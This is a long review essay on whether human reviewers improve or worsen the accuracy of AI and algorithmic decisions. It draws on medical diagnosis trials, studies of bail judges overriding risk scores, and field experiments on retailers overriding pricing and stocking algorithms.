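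### Experience was not enough

The later trial barely tests the effect of knowledge distance, because its participants knew their fields. Their results suggest that people can do worse than the AI alone even in their own fields. Being better than the AI at the task may matter more than knowing the field, and the participants' average of 3.52 without help implies that many were not better. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise find in their 2026 data that the strongest predictor of how much AI helps people is whether the human or the AI does better alone.

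They also find that crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks, benefit less from AI than others. Most of Merali's participants came from crowdwork platforms, though they were strictly screened. Professionals working for their own clients might take more care over which parts of the AI's output they keep or change.

People who lack experience can still improve on a model's answers. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, gave 112 people without a background in aviation nine questions about a flight manual of over 400 pages. Each person had a chatbot that used a small, medium or large model to search the manual. With all three models, people using the chatbot answered more accurately than the chatbot did when it got each question once. They could rephrase a question, and they had the manual open beside the chat, so they could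 check an answer without knowing about planes.

The 2025 result is hard to apply to review, mainly because nobody in the trial reviewed a finished draft. Participants started with a task and a chatbot, and had to get a good answer out of it themselves. People who receive a complete draft may well keep more of it when it is good. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, beginners deleted much less of the better AI drafts and made fewer major rewrites. If professionals behave the same way, reviewers would lose less of a strong model's quality than the chatbot users did.

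## Patients and clinicians acting on AI diagnoses

Merali's participants had to get an answer from a chatbot before they could judge it. In most medical experiments, people are given the AI's diagnosis and the researchers know whether it is right, so they can count how many wrong diagnoses people fix and how many correct ones they overturn. Participants range from patients to professors. If expertise makes review safe, professors should overturn fewer correct diagnoses than beginners.

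Clinicians mostly do better with AI than without it, but usually worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI alone less often than expected.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

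In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

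Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They also did worse than the control group, which had no chatbot. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at about 48% at most. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

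Only part of this is a failure of review. In the actual chats, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, so about 26 percentage points were lost before the user had a good suggestion to accept or reject. At least another 34 points were lost because the user didn't list a relevant condition that had come up in the chat.

The earlier loss happens largely because users give the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the chats and found that 16 users began with only part of the relevant information, though seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an old outpatient study by Hampton and colleagues, in which the referral letter and the history led to the finally accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new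 patients. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the models, which had the medical knowledge to ask about missing symptoms but no training objective that made them ask.

Better input would not have prevented every error. When two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

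Some of the loss occurs even without human users. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for models given the full scenario. Splitting a case between one party with the facts and another with the medical knowledge seems to reduce accuracy in itself.

The later loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, is a failure of judgement. The chats contained 2.21 suggested conditions on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. This is about what one would expect from non-experts choosing among several plausible disease names.

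The drop somewhat exaggerates how badly users chose, because their lists were shorter than the chatbots' and a longer list is more likely to include a relevant condition. A chatbot limited to one answer would also have scored below 69%.

People without medical training caught some mistakes, and in a few chats they got the model to correct itself. Some errors can be spotted without medical knowledge, such as when one chatbot recommended Australia's emergency number in a study where everyone lived in the UK.

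Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. They note that newer models would probably do better alone, but that this might only widen the gap between the models and their users. People may also describe a real headache more fully than one they have read about.

A little medical training may help people use AI diagnoses much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The tasks differ too much from Bean and colleagues' scenarios for a direct comparison, but these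 students clearly recognized many correct answers that they couldn't have produced themselves.

### Ear specialists and trainees rejecting the AI

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors at three levels of expertise on the same 100 images. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents decided whether each image showed chronic otitis media (here, a perforated eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they repeated the task with the AI's diagnosis on the screen.

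| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Rejected the AI when their first diagnosis differed from it | 26 of 76 (34.2%) | 30 of 187 (16.0%) | 48 of 236 (20.3%) |
| Were right after rejecting it | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) |

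All three groups did much better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Professors rejected the AI most often. Junior residents rejected it less often but were usually wrong when they did.

When professors rejected the AI's answer, they were right 42% of the time, which should be compared with the AI's accuracy on the same images. The published counts imply that the professors were right 11 times and the AI 13 to 15 times. When senior residents rejected the AI, they were right 14 times and the AI between 10 and 16 times. Rejecting the AI therefore made little difference to accuracy in these more experienced groups. Junior residents' lack of knowledge made their rejections harmful, since they were right 8 times and the AI at least 32 times.

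The professors still ended up five points below the AI. Out of 300 readings, they corrected 11 of the AI's 15 errors but replaced 27 of its 285 right answers with wrong ones. In about half of those 27 cases, they had diagnosed the same image correctly three months earlier and now changed their answer, even though the AI's diagnosis agreed with their earlier one.

Yi and colleagues attribute such changes to readers' inconsistency over time rather than to the AI. That is reasonable if the question is whether the AI misled the clinicians. But the changes still count as clinician errors in a comparison with the AI alone, because the right diagnosis was on the screen and the clinicians entered another one. The median reading took three seconds, so some of these errors may have been slips, against which expertise offers limited protection.

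Senior residents had the highest final accuracy. They corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors than professors did, but they got wrong only 4% to 5% of the cases the AI had got right. Keeping right answers matters more than correcting errors when the AI is right 95% of the time.

The study included only three professors, so the ranking of professors and senior residents is uncertain. The AI was wrong on only five images, and the correction rates might have been quite different with another five.

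How the researchers established the right answers may also favor the AI. The same two ear specialists labeled the training and test images, and the researchers dropped every image on which the two disagreed. The AI therefore learned to reproduce the judgement of the specialists whose labels it was tested against. Some of the professors' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with those two specialists.

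### Right answers that doctors didn't take up

In the ear study, the AI was wrong so rarely that even good reviewers could add little. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues used harder cases in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026). Their 97 participants, about three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

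Doctors were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. Using AI closed only about half of the gap between the doctors' accuracy and GPT-5's.

Whether the revisions look reassuring or alarming depends on the baseline. Compared with doctors working alone, the revisions helped far more often than they hurt. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, and the doctors corrected 85 of them. In the 69 cases where the first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, only one answer became wrong.

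The other 93 cases matter more when the comparison is with GPT-5 alone. In each, the doctor saw a correct suggestion but submitted an answer that didn't include it. These cases count towards the damage rate even though the doctors only stuck with what they already thought. The doctors could have added GPT-5's diagnosis to their top three without giving up their own favorite.

The before-and-after figures probably overstate how much the AI helped, so the comparison between the randomized groups is safer. Doctors in the AI group got 25.4% right on their first try, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. Perhaps they put less effort into a first answer when they knew help was coming, or perhaps the groups differed by chance.

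The benefit of AI didn't differ significantly by specialty or years of experience, though Bentegeac and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out such differences.

Doctors using AI sometimes come closer to its accuracy than this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with theirs and commented on where they disagreed. Blinded graders scored their diagnostic reasoning. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it went first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on the analysis, which was not significantly higher than either group with AI. Years of experience made no significant difference either.

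An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues used the same cases and scoring scheme but a more ordinary chatbot. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, access to the chatbot raised doctors' scores by only about two points, while the model alone outscored them by 16 points. The doctors in the later trial may have had more practice with AI. Still, how the AI presents a disagreement may matter more than the doctor's years of experience.

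### Experts and non-experts on Barrett's esophagus

Barrett's esophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how 22 endoscopists, four of them classed as experts, judged videos of it with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Based on the published counts, the endoscopists were 68.7% accurate without AI and 74.5% accurate with it, while the AI alone was 85.1% accurate.

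Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one when the AI was also right. This is weak evidence against relying on experts, because it happened in only 11 of 1,034 decisions, five by experts and six by non-experts. With a p-value of 0.042, one or two different decisions could have made the difference non-significant.

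Roser and colleagues suggest algorithm aversion as the reason. That is an odd explanation, because the AI agreed with these doctors' first answers. The doctors may just have been inconsistent on a second viewing, like the ear specialists.

In a much larger group of 154 errors, the doctor started out wrong and stayed wrong even though the AI was right. Aversion to the AI or overconfidence is a more plausible explanation here. Experts who started out wrong stayed wrong in 41 of the 57 cases where the AI was right (72%), and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%). In interviews, doctors often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

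Overall, the experts were no safer as reviewers. They corrected 33% of the AI's errors and lost 19% of its right answers, while non-experts corrected 37% and also lost 19%. These comparisons are rough because the paper may contain an error in how it divides the doctors or their decisions. It attributes 282 decisions to the four experts, when four doctors out of 22 would normally account for about 190.

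### What experience changes

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest evidence for the value of experience. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

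Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. They corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced radiologists did, but still failed to correct more than half of them.

Correction and damage rates can be calculated from these percentages, and the expected accuracy on the 40 mammograms follows from those rates. The table compares the rates with those from the ear and Barrett's studies. It gives ranges for residents because the published counts leave a few cases undetermined.

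| Reviewers | AI alone | Errors corrected (c) | Right answers lost (d) | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears: professors | 95% | 73% | 9% | 90% |
| Ears: senior residents | 95% | 56–68% | 4–5% | 94% |
| Ears: junior residents | 95% | 32–40% | 11% | 87% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 70% | 46% | 18% | 71% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 70% | 25% | 19% | 64% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced | 70% | 20% | 20% | 62% |
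| Barrett's: experts | 85% | 33% | 19% | 74% |
| Barrett's: non-experts | 85% | 37% | 19% | 75% |

In two of the three studies, experience greatly raised the correction rate but lowered the damage rate much less. Professors lost nearly as many right answers as junior residents did, and very experienced radiologists lost nearly as many as beginners. This is plausibly because experts know enough to recognize an error but are also more confident in their own opinions, including the wrong ones.

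If this pattern is general, expertise helps most when the AI is often wrong. The very experienced radiologists were roughly as accurate as an AI that was right 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same two rates would mean their review lowered accuracy to about 80%. They would probably reject that AI's answers less often, but they would have to reject far fewer to avoid doing harm.

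The wider literature is mixed, and most of it compares clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, not with AI alone. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine of the studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Non-experts have more room to improve, so a larger gain doesn't mean they are better reviewers. In the ear study, junior residents improved the most with AI but still performed worst.

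Jackson and colleagues report two studies that are more relevant to review, in which experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. This is consistent with the mammography result. Four studies found that experts agreed with AI less often overall than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues from similar evidence that junior doctors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from an incorrect one. But its own data on collapsed lungs suggest that specialists can need the help too, since emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI.

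Expert review clearly helped in at least one case. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, doctors revised AI drafts explaining end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Health professionals then rated the medical validity of the texts. An estimated 85.4% of the revised drafts scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6% of texts by doctors alone and 53.3% of unedited AI drafts. The AI alone was no better than the doctors alone, so this fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people added something when they were better than the AI. It also suggests that if the technologists' editing at IG did do harm, the problem was who did the editing rather than editing itself.

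### An AI that gradually fails

Hospitals may want human review mainly to catch AI malfunctions rather than ordinary mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested such review with 48 participants, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and 0% for the last ten.

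When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants were right 81% of the time, so they made its output worse. Because the AI made only one error in this block, participants must have given wrong answers in between 10% and 21% of the cases it got right, depending on how many of them caught the error.

In the later blocks, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people did unaided, the reverse of the ear and kidney results. When every recommendation was wrong, participants still got 58% right, but there were only two possible answers, so guessing would have got about 50%. A hospital with a broken AI would have done better to switch it off than to rely on these reviewers to correct it.

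Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants' trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Those who first classified each sound without help also became less confident in their first answers, even though these didn't become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

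Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which was meant to make them defer to it less and perform better. But in the last block, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The design of the last block may explain part of this. With two options and an AI that is always wrong, a doctor who judges first will find that the AI confirms every mistake and contradicts every correct judgment. Real malfunctions rarely make every answer wrong. The researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture in that block, which they meant as an extra warning sign but which may have confused people. The trial is therefore fair evidence that judging first doesn't solve the problem, but weak evidence that it does harm.

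Controlling for work experience didn't change the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few for a good test. AI training may not be enough either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians had 20 hours of AI literacy training. They still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the language model's recommendations were wrong.

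### Whether clinicians and models miss the same cases

If an AI's errors fall on cases that clinicians also find difficult, clinicians will correct few of them, however carefully they look. Overall accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall. Two AIs may both be right 90% of the time, but one may make mistakes that doctors would also make, while the other makes mistakes that doctors would easily notice.

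Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and the AI's before adopting a system, by having both diagnose the same cases separately. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. That is about twice the roughly seven shared errors expected if the two erred independently.

Their numbers also show how much accuracy depends on the reviewer's judgement. The model alone is right in 92.5% of cases and the clinician in 90.5%. A reviewer who always knew which of the two to believe would be right in 98.5%. In every 1,000 cases, a reviewer who always preferred their own answer would correct 60 of the model's 75 errors, a high correction rate of 80%, but would also replace 80 right answers with wrong ones and so be less accurate than the model alone.

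Physicians and language models appear to miss many of the same cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed. A physician who ignored the model completely would therefore be expected to correct roughly 30% to 38% of its errors.

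Other comparisons also suggest that doctors and language models tend to struggle with the same cases. *The PERFORM Study* found a correlation of 0.67 between the errors of language models and those of medical residents on obstetrics and gynecology questions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' scores on rare blood diseases correlated with two measures of the models' performance, at 0.57 and 0.65. Doctors still got some cases right that the models missed, and vice versa.

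Zöller and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer ones may make fewer errors that a doctor could catch. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems got the leading diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those, every physician who tried the case did too.

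Those eight cases are the hardest because of how they were selected, so they exaggerate the overlap for any single system. One of the five, a clinical system called Doctorina, was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the four general language models was right in 19 of those. Another AI could therefore have corrected many of Doctorina's errors, at least in hindsight.

Physicians' knowledge can still improve a model's answers. Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses with a formula that gave more weight to more accurate sources and to diagnoses that each source had ranked higher. Adding a single physician to a model generally made the combined answer more accurate, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The physician contributed an opinion but could not override the model. This suggests that clinicians who make AI output worse often do know something useful,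 and that the harm comes from how much weight they give that knowledge.

The benefit depends on clinicians and models forming their opinions separately. In a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. It had been instructed to assess each case independently before considering the doctor's answer.

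## Judges and shop managers overriding algorithms

In the medical experiments, people worked on test cases, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. They might take more care over real decisions. Courts and retailers offer a way to check this, because some have used predictive algorithms for years and let experienced staff overrule them. These algorithms produce a score, a forecast or a price rather than text, and they use a fixed list of facts, so the reviewer often knows something relevant that they don't take into account. That should make it easier for an expert to improve on their output.

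### Bail decisions in an American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) examines how 62 judges decided 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges choose whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

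An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of a new arrest from facts such as age and criminal record. It recommends detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest risk and releasing the rest. The judge sees the recommendation in a report that also covers things the algorithm ignores, such as homelessness and the details of the charge. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

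A strict judge may see little misconduct because they release few people. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Court records can't answer this directly, because some of those low-scoring defendants stayed in jail, where they had no chance to miss a court date. But judges work in rotating shifts, and which judge a defendant gets is close to random, so on average all the judges see similar defendants. This allows an estimate in three steps:

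1. Take all defendants with scores below some cutoff. For each judge, plot the share of them that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Draw a line through the judges' points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone in the group would reveal its true misconduct rate, and the line estimates what that judge would have seen. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far.
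3. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate, then compare each judge with the algorithm.

### Worse than a lottery

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people.

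The overall averages show how a judge can do worse than a lottery. Judges released 83% of defendants, 15.9% of whom committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. For both figures to be right, the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9%. That 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

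The 69% estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share of judges could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% estimate is more certain. Its standard error is six points, and a version of the method that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge still gives at least 87%. Both estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the data would fit any share from 0% to 98%.

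The results are similar when the researchers count only violent new arrests, and weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gives 91% instead of 90%. So the results would probably hold even if the judges cared more about preventing violence than about missed court dates.

The algorithm is a simple points system, and at its recommended release rate it beats the lottery by only about one percentage point (13.8% against 14.7%). A more sophisticated algorithm did better than 95% of the judges.

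### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so complementarity does occur in real courtrooms. To study why, Angelova and colleagues put every judge with more than a 10% chance of matching or beating the algorithm into a "high-skill" group. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower under this group than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher under the remaining judges. Luck probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same results they then compared.

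The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor made no significant difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that one such result could be due to chance.

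The researchers then trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. So the groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacks.

The less skilled judges gave weight to facts that predict little, such as a missing phone number or an out-of-state address. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was also 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges' release rate hardly changed.

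People like this may do better with a consistent copy of their own judgment. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, modeled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminum retailer, then showed salespeople their model's price while they were quoting. Profits rose, even though the models lacked any private knowledge the salespeople had of their customers.

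It is less clear what the better judges knew. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on race. But adding the rest of the risk report to the imitation model still explained almost none of the better judges' advantage.

The better judges may also have prevented misconduct rather than predicted it. They were 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision and nine points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If such conditions reduce misconduct, some of these judges' advantage would come from the conditions rather than from knowing whom to release.

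### Merchants who kept slow-selling car parts

Retailers can test overrides by ignoring some at random, which a court could hardly justify doing. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's algorithm flagged poorly selling parts for removal from particular stores, and its merchants, the head-office staff who choose the stock, could keep them. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the merchants kept flagged parts more than half the time. For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and the algorithm's in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products.

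The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for parts new to the market, but the great majority of parts were in the mature or declining stages of their life cycle, where overrides reduced it.

A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. But dealerships repair cars under warranty with parts bought directly from manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are in demand. Interviews showed that the merchants regularly got this information from their suppliers. For an old part, the algorithm has years of sales data, and a merchant's hunch is more likely to add noise.

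The company didn't randomize who talked to suppliers, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Still, the same merchants made money on new parts and lost it on old ones, so the loss doesn't mean they were simply bad at their jobs.

In FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, researchers describe their non-randomized study of one product category at a car-parts retailer. Managers overrode 48% of an algorithm's stocking recommendations. Overrides they probably shouldn't have made accounted for 38% of all decisions, which leaves about 10% as good overrides. In another 10% of decisions, they perhaps should have overridden the algorithm but didn't.

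These figures imply that the managers corrected about half of the algorithm's errors (c ≈ 0.50) but also spoiled nearly half of its right recommendations (d ≈ 0.47). They made the right decision 53% of the time, whereas the algorithm alone would have been right about 80% of the time. The researchers nevertheless recommend keeping human discretion, because managers added value on new products and where demand was volatile. A tally of decisions also counts a costly mistake the same as a trivial one.

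Some of the bad overrides came from pressure rather than ignorance. Independent store owners worried more about cash and preferred to hold less stock. When managers overrode the algorithm for these stores, they reduced stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. These reductions tended to be worse decisions because the parts would probably have sold.

### Discounts at Zalando

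At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialize in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower the price further. They may spot a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But the average category has about 39,000 products, and managers apply the same discount in every country.

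*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. To limit the business risk, it included only the half of overrides with the lowest expected profit margin relative to the algorithm's price. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products and included all overrides. The table shows how blocking affected products that managers had tried to discount.

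| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half only | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% |

Overall, the overrides did no clear harm, and the better half were valuable. It is unclear how much harm the worse half did, because blocking similar overrides raised profit by 237% in one experiment and by a statistically insignificant 11% in the other. The 237% is so large partly because the products in the first experiment earned little to begin with, and some of them, taken together, lost money with the overrides in place.

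Both experiments may also make the algorithm look better than it is. Blocking the discounts cut sales of these products by 65% in the first experiment and 39% in the second. Unsold clothes go out of fashion and may later need even bigger discounts, which a two-week experiment wouldn't measure.

Huelden and colleagues attribute much of the harm from managers' overrides to uniform pricing. Discounts varied more between countries when the company blocked overrides, as one would expect if managers had been ignoring local differences in demand.

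The good overrides may have come partly from managers' freedom to make larger price changes, as well as from what they knew. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, in case its forecast is badly wrong, but managers can exceed those limits. This would explain how the company's software could identify overrides that were better than the prices it had set itself.

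Such opportunities may shrink as the software improves. A later Zalando algorithm earned about 6% more profit than the earlier mix of manual and algorithmic pricing, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of High-Frequency Pricing in E-commerce*.

### When private information is worth an override

Knowing something the algorithm doesn't is not enough to make an override useful. In an appendix to a later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, work out how much a manager has to know. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the manager's adjustment. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

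var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

A manager's adjustment η makes the forecast more accurate only if cov(ε, η) < −½var(η), where ε is the algorithm's error. The adjustments have to offset the algorithm's errors reliably enough to outweigh the variation they add.

Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by ten units, half the time too high and half the time too low, and a manager moves each one by ten units. A move in the right direction removes the error, but a move in the wrong direction doubles it to 20 and quadruples the squared error from 100 to 400. The manager therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. A manager who is right 70% of the time does better than chance but still makes the forecasts worse. Moving each forecast by only five units lowers the break-even point to 62.5%.

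The merchants in the later experiment passed this test. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance, but the covariance term removed 4,130. Kesavan and colleagues report that the merchants' input raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

The gains were again much larger for new products, but merchants also helped on established products with high margins. The tenth of products with the highest margins produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Adjustments appear to have reduced profits in three of the lower-margin tenths, perhaps because merchants had less reason to make them carefully.

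Merchants in this experiment changed a forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, while those in the 2020 experiment overrode its output. That may be why one group gained and the other lost, but the experiments also differed in the decisions and sets of products involved.

All of these reviewers had access to facts outside the algorithm's data. Someone who checks a language model's answer against the same documents the model used has no such advantage. They can improve the answer only by understanding the documents better than the model did, which is what a non-expert is least able to do.

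### Job titles and override records

Employers usually grant override power based on position. The bail study suggests that position is a poor guide to who will use that power well, because all 62 judges held the same office and their results differed widely. Past results identified the better judges, but credentials and experience didn't. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges whose misconduct rate was predicted from the earlier cases to be one point higher than the algorithm's had a rate that was, on average, 0.69 points higher in the later cases.

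Junior staff can also contribute useful information. A shop assistant with no training in inventory planning might hear that the taxi firm next door is replacing its fleet, which is relevant to demand for parts. The assistant may not know how many brake pads to order as a result, so it might be better for them to report the fact than to change the order.

This is an argument for granting override rights based on each person's track record with each kind of decision. Averaging all of a car-parts merchant's overrides would hide that they were good with new parts and bad with old ones.

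An evaluation of people who override algorithms has to measure their results rather than how often they override. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. Among the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, though, how often a judge overrode the algorithm was unrelated to performance.

Companies that forecast demand already have a measure of this kind, called forecast value added, which is the change in accuracy when a person adjusts the software's forecast. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved it. A company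 with records like these could keep the downward adjustments and ask for evidence for upward ones.

An individual's record takes a long time to become reliable. The average judge in the bail study released about 500 defendants in three and a half years. With a misconduct rate of around 16%, that gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is larger than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. A court could use such records to find the judges who are probably very good or very bad, but couldn't rank all 62.

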